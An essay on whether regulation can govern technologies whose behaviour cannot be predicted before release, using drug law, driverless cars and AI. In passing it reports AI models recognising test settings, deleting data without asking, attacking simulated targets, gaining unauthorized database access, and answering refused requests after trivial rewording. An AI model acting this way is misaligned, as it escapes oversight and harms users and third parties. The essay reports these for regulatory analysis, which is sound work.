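# Can regulation work for technologies whose behavior cannot be predicted before deployment?

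## What is unpredictable, and what regulation can do about it

Most safety regulation depends on predicting what a product will do. An engineer can calculate the load a beam will bear before anyone walks over it, so a building code can set a minimum. Drugs, driverless cars and artificial intelligence (AI) models are harder to predict. Tests in laboratories and on tracks reveal much of their behavior, but some of it appears only when large numbers of people use them, and even their makers cannot foresee all of it. Whether regulation can work for such technologies depends on what is unpredictable about them and how much foresight a given form of regulation needs. Some people conclude that it cannot work, because rules written before release will target the wrong harms and rules written afterwards will come too late.

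Doctors had spent years prescribing semaglutide, the active substance in the diabetes and obesity medicines Ozempic, Rybelsus and Wegovy, when the safety committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) concluded that it has a very rare side effect, an eye condition called NAION that may cause loss of vision. It may affect up to 1 in 10,000 users, according to EMA's *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect* (2025). A driverless car may behave unexpectedly in a single unusual sequence of events. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, struck her, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. AI companies may know when they release a model that their tests have not settled what it can do. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because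 their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

### What "unpredictable" can mean

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, because the software usually picks its words partly at random. No one can predict which answer a user will get, but it may still be possible to estimate how often the answers will be wrong. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight gave the example of champagne producers, who don't know which bottles will burst. Because a nearly constant proportion does, they book the loss as a fixed cost, like wages. Knight explained that fire insurers do the same for houses by pooling many owners. A regulator who cares about the total harm from a product can often use the proportion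 of failures without having to predict each one.

The proportion carries over only if the new cases resemble the old ones. Knight observed that buildings never form as uniform a class as throws of a die, which is why insurers keep subdividing their classes and adjusting the rate for special circumstances. The problem also arises with AI models. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Where this occurs, an error rate measured in testing may not hold after release.

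Harms also differ in what is unknown about them. Some have an unknown rate, meaning that people can name the harm but don't know how often it will happen. Help with biological weapons is an example, because the companies tested for it but could not determine how much help their models would give. Observation reduces this kind of uncertainty, though it may take a great deal of observation. Large studies suggest that semaglutide roughly doubles the risk of NAION in adults with type 2 diabetes. EMA estimates that this means about one additional case for every 10,000 people who take the medicine for a year. A trial that followed 5,000 such patients for a year would produce half an additional case on average, and could easily produce none.

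Nobody tests for an unknown kind of harm before release, because nobody has thought of it. Car designers in 1908, for example, did not have lead in gasoline on any list of hazards. The border between the two categories depends on how specifically one describes the harm. Doctors already knew of the eye disease NAION, but the product information for semaglutide did not list it as a side effect until EMA's review. A tester who had written down "damage to the eye" would have foreseen the general kind of harm but not the specific disease.

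It also matters who lacks the knowledge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts how tobacco companies learned from internal research that cigarettes cause cancer, then kept selling them and funded decades of denial campaigns. Smokers and governments remained uncertain about the harm long after the companies knew. AI developers likewise know some things that the public and governments don't. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use, and that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their products. A duty to disclose can narrow that gap, but it doesn't help when developers don't know either. For example, researchers do not yet fully understand how the contents of a model's training data give rise to its capabilities.

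### Risk and uncertainty

Knight is best known for distinguishing *risk* from *uncertainty*. A decision involves risk when people know the distribution of outcomes over a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as with fires. It involves uncertainty when they don't know the distribution, generally because the situation is so nearly unique that, in Knight's words, "it is impossible to form a group of instances." People still act under uncertainty, and may even express their estimates as numbers, but those numbers aren't based on a record of similar cases. Champagne breakage is a risk in this sense. The chance that a particular AI model will one day help somebody build a working weapon is, at least for now, an uncertainty, because there are no comparable events to count.

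Economists have disputed whether anything belongs in the second category. SUERF's *radical uncertainty*, an essay from a European forum on money and finance, traces the challenge to the 1940s, when theorists including Milton Friedman and L. J. Savage derived the existence of subjective probabilities from axioms about rational choice. On that view, a rational person can assign a probability to any event, even one with no past record. Knight had already conceded part of this, since he accepted that whether a probability is measured or guessed makes no practical difference to someone facing one isolated decision. Regulators are seldom in that position, because they decide about whole classes of products and have to defend their numbers to companies and courts that need not accept their guesses.

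A similar dispute concerns the EU AI Act, a 2024 law, amended in 2026, that regulates AI systems according to their level of risk. Article 3 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Professor Moore, who works on European AI standards, objects in the Institute for the Future of Work's *Inside the Black Box* (2025) that nobody can quantify risk when hazards are unpredictable and arise in unknown future environments. The objection seems right for unknown kinds of harm but is too strong for unknown rates, since an authority can often establish that a rate is below some limit without knowing it exactly.

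Knight also briefly mentioned a further class of events, "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgment. Unknown kinds of harm belong to this class, and subjective probabilities are of limited help with them. Someone can put a 5% chance on "a serious harm that we have not thought of", and that estimate might justify holding money or staff in reserve, but testers can't use it to decide what to test for.

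### Collingridge's dilemma

This kind of ignorance tends to fade with time, but the British scholar David Collingridge argued that it fades too late. His 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* contains the standard statement of the problem. Early in a technology's life, when people could still change it easily, they do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

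Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the depletion of oil. These effects are now obvious, but the car is hard to change. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) presents the argument as a formal dilemma. Trying to control a technology by predicting its consequences fails because the predictions are unreliable, and reacting to the consequences as they unfold fails because the technology has become rigid.

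One cause of the rigidity is that developed technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Another is that interest groups form around a technology and resist changes to it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, treats this cause as central. AI may be becoming hard to change in a similar way. A small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and Bengio and colleagues point out that repairing a model after deployment disrupts the operations that depend on it.

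*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), like much other writing on AI policy, pairs the dilemma with the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change. Bengio and colleagues describe a variant they call the evidence dilemma, in which waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed, while acting too early can entrench ineffective measures. This adds to Collingridge the possibility that a bad rule may become as hard to remove as a bad technology.

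*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) finds that the dilemma rests on assumptions about time, knowledge and who holds the power to intervene. It also remarks that Collingridge was not very specific about what counts as "early" and "late". The assumption about knowledge is the easiest to question, because a new technology can cause harm in a familiar way. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that "even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements," and a chemist can work out a good deal about a factory's emissions even if its products are new. Similarly, driverless cars injure people mainly in collisions, as other cars do. The same article lists harder cases: newly identified causal mechanisms, risks that depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation, and technological capabilities that are diffuse, expansive and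 weakly defined. General-purpose AI seems to fit the last two fairly well.

Collingridge did not regard the dilemma as insurmountable, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) argues against gloomier readings. He gave up on better prediction and asked for "corrigible" decisions, meaning those where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake costs little, and they can soon undo it. Genus and Stirling explain that in practice this means keeping several technical options open, preferring options with low fixed costs, and being wary of projects with long lead times, large units and specialized infrastructure. Collingridge admitted that such flexibility is usually expensive.

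Croy thinks the expense of flexibility defeats the argument as Collingridge stated it. A developer has to decide how much to spend on flexibility, which requires some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. Someone who could not foresee air pollution in 1908 could not have judged how much to spend on monitoring it. Croy's solution is to treat knowledge as a matter of degree. Forecasts for the electric car in 1990 were far from perfect, but far better than any forecast for the car in 1908, and most technologies fall between complete ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late. This seems a fair correction. It keeps Collingridge's preference for reversible decisions and makes the amount of reversibility depend on what people can predict.

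### Four forms of regulation

Lawyers call regulation *ex ante* when it applies before harm occurs, as standards, tests and permits do, and *ex post* when it applies afterwards, as liability and penalties do. Standards, staged release, post-market surveillance and liability all depend on knowledge, but they differ in who needs to know what.

Standards come first in time, and there are three types. A *design standard* tells the maker how to build the product, for example by requiring two independent braking systems in every driverless car. A *performance standard* sets a required result, such as a ceiling on injury crashes per million miles, and lets the maker decide how to achieve it. *Management-based regulation* requires the maker to run a documented process for finding and reducing risks, which an authority can check. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*,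 the law professor Cary Coglianese explains what each type requires of the regulator. To write a design standard for machine learning, a regulator would have to know how firms should build, train and use their algorithms. A performance standard requires an outcome that the regulator can state clearly and then monitor. "Fair" and "safe" are not yet clear enough, because someone still has to decide how safe is safe enough. Governments already apply management-based regulation to food safety and the security of chemical plants, and Coglianese and Colton Crum recommend it for AI. Because the firm looks for the risks itself, the regulator needs less knowledge of the product, but it must be able to tell whether the firm is seriously trying to reduce risks or only producing documents.

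In a *staged release*, the maker widens access to a product in steps, and each step depends on what the previous one showed. Drug trials work this way, moving from a small group of volunteers to hundreds and often thousands of patients. Some AI companies have adopted a conditional version. Twelve of them published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which Bengio and colleagues describe as plans for measures, such as restricting access, that take effect when a model reaches a given level of capability. Nobody has to know the rate of harm before the first step, but someone has to decide what finding would stop the next one. The harm also has to appear while a step lasts, so staged release would miss a cancer that takes twenty years to develop.

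*Post-market surveillance* is the systematic collection of evidence about how a product behaves once it is in general use. The semaglutide case shows the usual order of events. Danish patients' first reports of NAION reached the national regulator in the summer of 2024, and two studies using Danish health registers followed. The regulator then pressed for a separate European review, according to the Danish Medicines Agency's *PRAC assesses that NAION could be a very rare side effect* (2025). By the end of May 2025 it had received 28 reports. Reports alone could not have shown whether semaglutide was responsible, because people who never take it also develop NAION, at a rate of about one case per 10,000 person-years, inferred from EMA's figures for diabetics. Surveillance therefore needs a count of users and a comparison group, as well as a doctor or patient who suspects a connection, but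 nobody has to have identified the harm before release. California applied part of this idea to AI with SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency and incident reporting for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

Courts impose *liability* only after someone has been injured and brought a claim. Under *negligence*, the maker pays only for harm that reasonable care would have avoided, so the court must decide what a careful maker could have known and done. *Strict liability* removes the question of fault, although for products the claimant usually still has to show a defect. Even then, what the maker could have foreseen can matter, because some legal systems allow a *development-risk defence*, under which the manufacturer avoids liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of knowledge at the relevant time. Courts also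 need evidence of what caused the harm. Bengio and colleagues doubt that such evidence will always exist for AI, because harms are hard to trace to specific design choices and because developers, application builders, deployers and users share the responsibility. The prospect of paying may change a maker's conduct long before any lawsuit, but only for harms the maker can imagine. The economist Steven Shavell's well-known comparison of liability with regulation is based partly on whether the maker or the regulator knows more about a danger.

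## Does unpredictability defeat the case for regulation?

The argument that nobody can regulate an unpredictable technology has three premises. Legislators have to say what a rule should prevent. Nobody can say in advance what the technology will do. And a mistaken rule does harm by keeping useful products from people or giving them false confidence in dangerous ones. If all three are true, governments should wait until they know more, or leave the matter to courts and markets.

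### Who makes the argument

The most general argument that AI behavior cannot be predicted is a proof by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) starts by supposing that a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the system. This contradicts the definition of superintelligence, so the prediction must be impossible. Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which establishes that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will show a particular nontrivial behavior. The paper quotes the lawyer Yavar Bathaee, who doubts that laws can steer what programs do, or discourage the harm they cause, when nobody can predict their behavior.

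Even if the proof is correct, it does not rule out the kinds of prediction regulators need. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict each move it would make, but they could predict that it would try to win, and it won. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction remains possible and that outcomes can be easier to predict than the steps leading to them. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for checking the behavior of all programs, but engineers can still prove that a particular program behaves in certain ways. Yampolskiy concludes that AI will never be 100% safe but that "we can still strive for Safer AI." This is a good reason not to promise perfect safety, but regulators rarely promise that for any product.

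Bronwyn Howell, who studies technology regulation at Victoria University of Wellington and the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, relies instead on the distinction between risk and uncertainty. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) argues that the European Union and the United States have based their AI policies on risk management, which presumes knowledge of outcomes that nobody has and so cannot prevent harms that nobody could have foreseen. Howell expects some harm while society learns, and recommends rules for specific uses rather than for AI in general, ways to redress harm, and insurance to manage the consequences.

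A milder version of the argument is that governments should wait. In an interview published as *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), Howell notes that the usual advice for decisions under uncertainty is to "wait to get a little bit more information" before regulating. Governments can keep their tools ready in case of a disaster, and they won't need them if none happens.

Other writers start from the same uncertainty and want more regulation, or a different kind. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, agrees that risk-based rules wrongly assume people can list the harms in advance, but recommends that before adopting a rule, regulators simulate how companies would respond to it. Kaminski, in *The Developing Law of AI*, objects that risk regulation is too light, because it tries to improve AI systems without addressing whether anyone should use them at all.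 Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, calls risk regulation "a good way of dealing with AI as a revolutionary, unpredictable, new technology", but criticizes it for doing little to make AI companies trustworthy as sources of information. Unpredictability alone evidently doesn't determine how much regulation there should be, because the conclusion depends on the other two premises.

### Rules that need no forecast

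A rule can cover dangers that its drafters cannot name, as American drug law has shown. In 1937, 105 people died after taking elixir sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug that its manufacturer had made into a liquid by mixing it with diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* recounts that the public outcry led to a 1938 law requiring companies to establish a drug's safety before selling it. That duty applied to every new drug, including ones with dangers that no legislator had heard of, whereas a ban on diethylene glycol would have protected people only from a repetition of the same accident.

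The thalidomide disaster shows how such a rule can work even when the testing is poor. The sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. According to a 2024 article on thalidomide myths from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was still reviewing the drug when these effects came to light, although people often say it had already rejected it. The article says there is no reason to think the FDA wouldn't eventually have approved thalidomide, and quotes two drug researchers who believe that even the stricter 1962 law would not have kept it off the American market.

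This is a serious criticism of the tests, but it also helps the case for requiring permission before sale. The FDA protected most Americans from the birth defects without predicting them, because the application was still pending when patients in other countries revealed the danger. The protection was incomplete because, as *Orphans in the Market* explains, companies before 1962 could freely distribute experimental drugs to qualified investigators as long as they labeled them as experimental. The protection also depended on other countries allowing sales first. If every government had waited, somebody would have had to discover the birth defects in a trial. AI companies often release a model in many countries at once, so a regulator may have no other country's experience to learn from.

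Rules can therefore govern what people do with a product instead of how the product behaves. A rule about process might require a company to test a model before release and record who approved it. A rule about exposure might keep the model out of hospitals until the company has tried it somewhere less dangerous, and a rule about information might require hospitals to report injuries. An inspector can check compliance with all of these rules without knowing what the model will do next.

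Howell concedes that testing before release works reasonably well for medicines. Scientists know that the people who could be hurt are those who take the drug, and they have some idea of what dose would be unsafe. The manufacturer also has contracts with the companies that handle the product. An AI model may contain software from many sources, and its developer may not control who adapts it later. These differences are real, but lack of control over distribution is a separate problem from unpredictability. Howell also makes medicine sound more predictable than it is. A Cato Institute essay on the politics of drug regulation points out that deciding whether to approve a drug is difficult partly because neither its risks nor its benefits can be known precisely. If chemists could calculate a drug's effects as engineers calculate the load on a beam, governments could publish a standard and would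 have much less need for trials.

Companies can follow rules about process without becoming safer. Paz describes companies that rearrange their decisions to stay below a regulatory threshold and comply for show. Howell worries that politicians will pass a law, congratulate themselves and leave the public with a false sense of security, while the paperwork drives out all but the richest developers. Both concerns are plausible. A company that doesn't know what to look for can document its search perfectly and find nothing. These rules can still limit how many people an unforeseen harm reaches and shorten the time before somebody notices it.

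### Control before release

Howell prefers law that applies after harm occurs, but unpredictability may weaken that kind of law most. Matthew Scherer made this point about AI in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). He gives the example of C-Path, a program that learned to estimate the prognosis of breast cancer patients. It found that the tissue around a tumor was a better guide than the cancerous cells themselves, which contradicted the prevailing medical view. Developers want AI partly because it can produce such surprises. They intend it to be capable of unforeseen behavior, even though they don't foresee or intend each particular act.

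Courts may struggle to assign liability for a system that goes on learning after its release, because its designers can neither control nor predict the experiences that shape it. A court might treat those experiences as a "superseding cause", an intervening event that frees the designer from liability, and then the victims might have nobody to sue. Regulators may also act too late to stop a system that its operators can no longer control. Scherer observes that such a loss of control limits what people can do about a system once it exists, but does not make it harder to regulate how companies develop it. If anything, a greater risk of losing control after release strengthens the case for regulating development.

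Scherer sees obstacles to regulating development that don't come from unpredictability. Programmers can work without large, visible facilities, they can be scattered across countries, they can combine components that other people made for other purposes, and outsiders may be unable to see how the result works. Scherer expected these obstacles to matter less in practice because the most important advances would come from large companies with ample money and computing power. That has largely been true of frontier models so far, but it is less reassuring for models that anyone can download and modify.

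Scherer proposes a new agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Makers and operators of certified systems would have limited liability. Companies could release or operate a system without certification, but they would face strict liability for it. This is an attractive way to handle disagreement about how dangerous a product is, since a company that is confident its product is safe can accept the liability. It works only if the company can pay damages, and the agency would still have to decide what evidence justifies a certificate.

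### Uncertainty about safety

In the interview, Howell calls uncertainty "a two-sided thing", meaning that a regulator who cannot foresee a technology's harms cannot foresee its benefits either, and may block something valuable. This is true, but the same uncertainty also leaves no basis for confidence that the technology is safe.

Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion a year and halve the chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The rule is worth its cost if the annual chance of the accident without it is above 2%, because half of 2% of $100 billion is $1 billion. A critic who replies that nobody can estimate this chance has not shown that it is below 2%. If the critic is right, the decision has to be based on other considerations, such as whether people could repair the damage and whether the government could easily repeal the rule.

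Howell offers some evidence that the danger is small. Researchers at Stanford University counted 123 incidents of harm from AI in 2023, a tiny number compared with the daily use of ChatGPT and similar products. But the count covers only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, and a low rate of ordinary incidents is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Relying on the count is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Howell's argument, because if past incidents are a fair guide to how often AI will cause harm, regulators can use them too.

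Another of Howell's reasons for optimism is that companies have no interest in releasing harmful products. This argument is strongest when customers suffer the harm themselves and can tell where it came from. It is weaker when the harm falls on people who aren't customers, or when the company can hide what it knows, as tobacco companies did for decades.

Optimistic forecasts can also fail. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that argues AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but it missed two thirds of cases. A hospital that adopted the tool for its expected benefits was also relying on a prediction.

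Howell's alternative doesn't avoid the problem, because an insurer can't set a price without some estimate of future claims. Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies.

### What a mistaken rule costs

The premise about cost has the best evidence. After the thalidomide disaster, Congress passed the 1962 Kefauver–Harris Amendments, which required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published a study of what this had cost consumers. He compared the number of drugs with new active ingredients that companies introduced each year with his estimate of how many they would have introduced under the old law.

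*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) reports that Peltzman's model predicted 41 new drugs a year after 1962, but the actual number was 16, about 60% lower. The prediction was close to the pre-1962 average of 40 a year, and *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) defends it by noting that the model had tracked the earlier market well. Peltzman also compared the United States with Britain, where the 1962 amendments did not apply. American introductions fell by 54% relative to British ones, so the decline is hard to attribute to a worldwide shortage of new ideas.

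The law was meant to keep useless drugs off the market, so fewer new drugs would be a good result if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman therefore looked for signs that the drugs introduced after 1962 were better. If the FDA was filtering out bad drugs, the new ones should have kept their sales for longer, because doctors would have had less reason to abandon them. He found that their sales lasted no longer than those of earlier drugs. Drugs that the American Medical Association judged ineffective even made up a somewhat larger share of sales than before. Peltzman concluded that the amendments had left consumers worse off, by about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

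Development also became slower and more expensive. By 1976, developing a new drug cost an estimated $24 million, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, and took most of a decade instead of a couple of years, according to a Cato Institute article on drug approval. Delay can be very costly in an emergency. Mulligan estimated that waiting half a year for COVID-19 vaccines cost the United States about a trillion dollars, according to a summary of the work by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute.

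The weakest part of Peltzman's study seems to be the evidence that the missing drugs were worth having. He judged drugs partly by whether they kept their sales, which assumes that doctors learn from experience which ones work. Doctors can't easily learn this when an illness often improves without treatment, which is why researchers run controlled trials. Counting drugs also gives a minor variation the same weight as a breakthrough. The figure of 41 is a projection, so the gap between 41 and 16 includes the effect of anything else that changed after 1962, except to the extent that the comparison with Britain corrects for it.

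Other critics think the usual account of overregulation is too simple. *Need for NAMs*, a review of failures in drug development, mentions the argument that demanding requirements make companies choose their candidates more carefully, so each is more likely to be approved. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive that accounts of FDA "overreach" ignore the agency's record of flexibility, for example with drugs for HIV and cancer. Peltzman's findings nevertheless had a lasting influence on policy. Mulligan notes that the Economic Report of the President, an annual White House publication, cited them in 1975, 1987 and 1989.

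The 1962 amendments probably imposed a large cost, though its exact size remains in doubt. This suggests that rules can be expensive even when they don't depend on forecasts. The amendments required companies to produce evidence rather than predict what a drug would do, and producing it was expensive enough to keep many drugs from ever reaching patients. However, Peltzman studied the added requirement to prove effectiveness. His results don't count against the requirement to show safety, which dated from 1938 and already applied throughout the earlier years he used for comparison.

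The harm done by such a rule also depends on how strict it is. Demanding more evidence keeps out more useless drugs but also more good ones. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, a recent article on the harm caused by delay, contrasts the usual statistical threshold of 2.5%, which limits how often a useless drug passes a trial by chance, with an optimal threshold of about 24% to 28% for terminal illnesses such as pancreatic cancer. The optimal threshold is higher because dying patients have little to lose from a drug that doesn't work. That reasoning applies less well to a product that endangers people who never chose to use it, as a driverless car or an AI model might.

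Governments can also reduce the harm from delay while keeping the rule. Under a 1992 law, the FDA collected fees from drug companies and in return had to meet performance goals for reviewing their applications. Mulligan cites research which found that these reforms benefited consumers considerably, with minimal loss of safety. But the reforms took thirty years to arrive, and the harm from a regulatory mistake depends partly on how long it takes to correct.

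### Waiting for evidence

Governments deciding whether to wait face the evidence dilemma, since they can act too early or too late. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, attributes the dilemma to how quickly AI changes.

Howell's advice to wait is sound only if the harm in the meantime is small or repairable, the missing information arrives, and the government can act when it does. Ziosi's account gives reasons to doubt the first two conditions for frontier AI. The companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the public may learn little by waiting unless somebody makes the companies share it. Some evidence comes only from harm that has already happened. In the year after California passed SB 53, models found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to external databases, risks that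 had been hypothetical until then.

SB 53 is meant to get the evidence sooner. The law lets companies design their own methods of managing risk, but it requires them to disclose the evidence behind those methods and gives government bodies the power to check companies' claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. This approach removes much of the conflict between regulating and waiting, because a government can postpone detailed rules about how models should behave while requiring the information it would need to write them.

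It will not necessarily produce the right evidence, and even good evidence protects people only if someone acts on it. A company that chooses its own tests may avoid testing for harms it would rather not find, and neither the company nor the state can test for something nobody has thought of. Ziosi adds that California still needs to improve its ability to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

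Some things can be learned only by releasing a technology, which is Howell's fair reply to anyone who would rather delay the technology than the rules. People may use a model in ways its developers never imagined, and Howell thinks these uses are the deepest source of uncertainty. This is a reason to release a model to some people and watch what happens, but it doesn't justify releasing it to everyone at once.

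### Preparing for harm in general

Another response to unpredictability is to worry less about what a model will do and more about whether society can withstand it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for a version of this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a new research organization, STABL. They regard advanced AI as a transformative technology, but expect the speed at which people and organizations change to limit its effects more than the speed at which models improve. They want a broad range of defenses, of which making models behave as intended is only one, and they call resilience the most neglected.

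The title refers to a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society against how seriously they take the obstacles in its way. Many AI executives take the potential seriously and neglect the obstacles. More surprisingly, some of the industry's strongest critics do the same. They concentrate on slowing the technology down because they too expect it to overwhelm everything else. People in the opposite corner know the obstacles well but treat existing institutions as fixed and try to make the technology fit them. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously and want to reform the institutions, so they place themselves in the remaining corner, which they think few people occupy.

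Kapoor and colleagues use the example of drug development. Enthusiasts predict that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases, and skeptics answer that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are the bottleneck, but they think the skeptics should go on to ask how to make testing faster and more efficient. Faster, more efficient testing is also a sensible response to Peltzman, whose findings count against slow and expensive evidence more than against requiring evidence at all.

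Resilience is appealing under uncertainty because it often reduces harm whatever the cause. A hospital that can run on paper for a week is better protected against a faulty AI system, a cyberattack and a power failure, even if no one can predict which will happen. Resilience also helps when regulators cannot control the source of the harm. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which limits what rules for a few developers can achieve.

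But resilience isn't an alternative to regulation, since someone usually has to require it or pay for it. A hospital that abandons its paper system saves money immediately and may never face an emergency in which it needs that system. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that the adoption of AI in American critical infrastructure is already outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. Preparation also helps much less with harms that are irreversible or that spread faster than people can respond.

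### Where the argument holds

The argument from unpredictability is strongest against rules that describe a danger in detail before anyone understands it. Howell's example is the early law that required a man with a flag to walk in front of each car. Lawmakers knew that runaway horses hurt people, so they restricted the speed of cars, although a car was easier to control than a horse. Pedestrians learned to watch for the flag instead of the car, and were unprepared when the flag disappeared and cars went faster.

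Howell thinks the EU AI Act makes a similar mistake by concentrating on problems familiar from earlier systems, such as bias and deepfakes, and by listing the areas of society it should protect. The criticism is partly right, because a fixed list will miss an unknown kind of harm, but it is weaker for known harms whose frequency is uncertain. Bias in earlier systems, for example, is a good reason to check for it in new ones, even if nobody knows how common it will be.

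The flag law also imposed a definite burden on people based on a guess about how cars would hurt them. A law requiring drivers to report every serious collision would not have depended on such a guess, and legislators would have learned from the reports which dangers were new.

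## Estimating how much can be known before release

Regulators can require accident reports without estimating how often a product fails, but they need that estimate for many other decisions, such as whether a hospital may use the product or how many people should get it first. For these decisions, they have to find out what tests can predict about the product's behavior, and how precisely. Failures that people can name are the easiest to predict, because testers can count them without understanding their causes.

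### The rule of three

Suppose a company tests an AI model n times and sees no failures. If the model fails each test independently with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This gives the *rule of three*: if n representative tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The confidence level means that a model with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in at least 95% of such sets of n tests.

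After 10,000 tests without a failure, the company can be fairly confident that its model fails less than 3 times in 10,000. For a model with 100 million uses a day, that upper limit still allows 30,000 failures a day. Lowering it to 30 a day would take 10 million tests without a failure. A single failure among the original 10,000 tests would raise the limit to about 4.7 in 10,000. The true rate may be far below the limit, but no number of tests can show that it is zero.

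The same arithmetic applies to medicines. A year-long trial of 5,000 semaglutide patients with no cases of the eye disease NAION would show only that fewer than about 6 in 10,000 develop it each year. That limit is too high to rule out an additional risk of 1 in 10,000, and doctors often discover side effects this rare only after approval.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, provides a recent AI example. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with the new model, and an automated monitor graded any misbehavior from 0 to 4. The monitor flagged 34 tasks at level 3 or above, which includes acts such as deleting stored data without asking. None reached level 4, which covers behavior that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, level 4 flags occur in fewer than about 1 in 18,000 tasks of this kind. That limit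 is useful, but a million such tasks could still produce 55 level 4 flags. The limit also applies to the behavior itself only if the monitor misses nothing. If the monitor caught only half of the real cases, the limit would double.

### When the limit is wrong

The limit of 3/n holds only if the tests resemble real use. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment, and OpenAI included the results in its report. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, the model took malicious actions against simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500. A tester who used only the more explicit instructions would have underestimated the rate for users who leave them out by a factor of about thirty.

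Tests can also be too similar. Asking 100 questions in 100 different ways gives 10,000 tests, but a model that passes them all may still fail on a 101st question. The rule assumes that the tests are independent, so a company that counts near-copies separately will calculate a limit that is too low.

Another problem is that the product changes. OpenAI published its safety results for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, less than eleven weeks later. Even between releases, a company may rewrite a model's standing instructions or connect it to new tools. Strictly speaking, each change restarts the count from zero. In practice, the old results remain some evidence about the new system, but statistics alone cannot determine how much.

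Finally, the limit covers only the failures that graders look for. A model could do an unknown kind of harm in one of every ten tests, and the company would still record 10,000 tests without a failure.

### Sensitivity to wording

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem think such problems are bad enough to rule out regulation based on test scores. For *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), they took 160 dangerous requests, ten in each of 16 categories of harm, from AIRBench, an existing collection based on government regulations and company policies. A program rewrote the instructions and layout around each request in 20 ways without changing what it asked for. The group gave all the versions to 11 language models and had another model judge whether each of the 35,200 responses was a proper refusal.

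A model that had learned to refuse dangerous requests should refuse them regardless of how they are laid out. But for most of the models tested, the safety score differed by at least 5% between the best and worst wording, and for Mixtral 8x7B by as much as 20%. Sometimes changing lower case to upper case was enough to make a model answer a request it had refused.

Stanovsky and colleagues contrast safety tests for language models with crash tests for cars. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 100 km/h should also protect them at any lower speed, because engineers know how speed affects a collision. Nobody has a comparable theory of which changes to a request will affect a language model's behavior. They conclude that safety test scores are a poor guide to behavior in real use, and that approval based on them will certify unsafe systems.

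The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a score from a single wording is unreliable. One remedy is to test many wordings and report the average and the spread, as the experiment demonstrates. The gap between the best and worst of 20 wordings is also larger than the effect of a typical change in wording. The models were small and open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and the largest had 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Frontier models may be more or less sensitive to wording, so their sensitivity would have to be measured separately.

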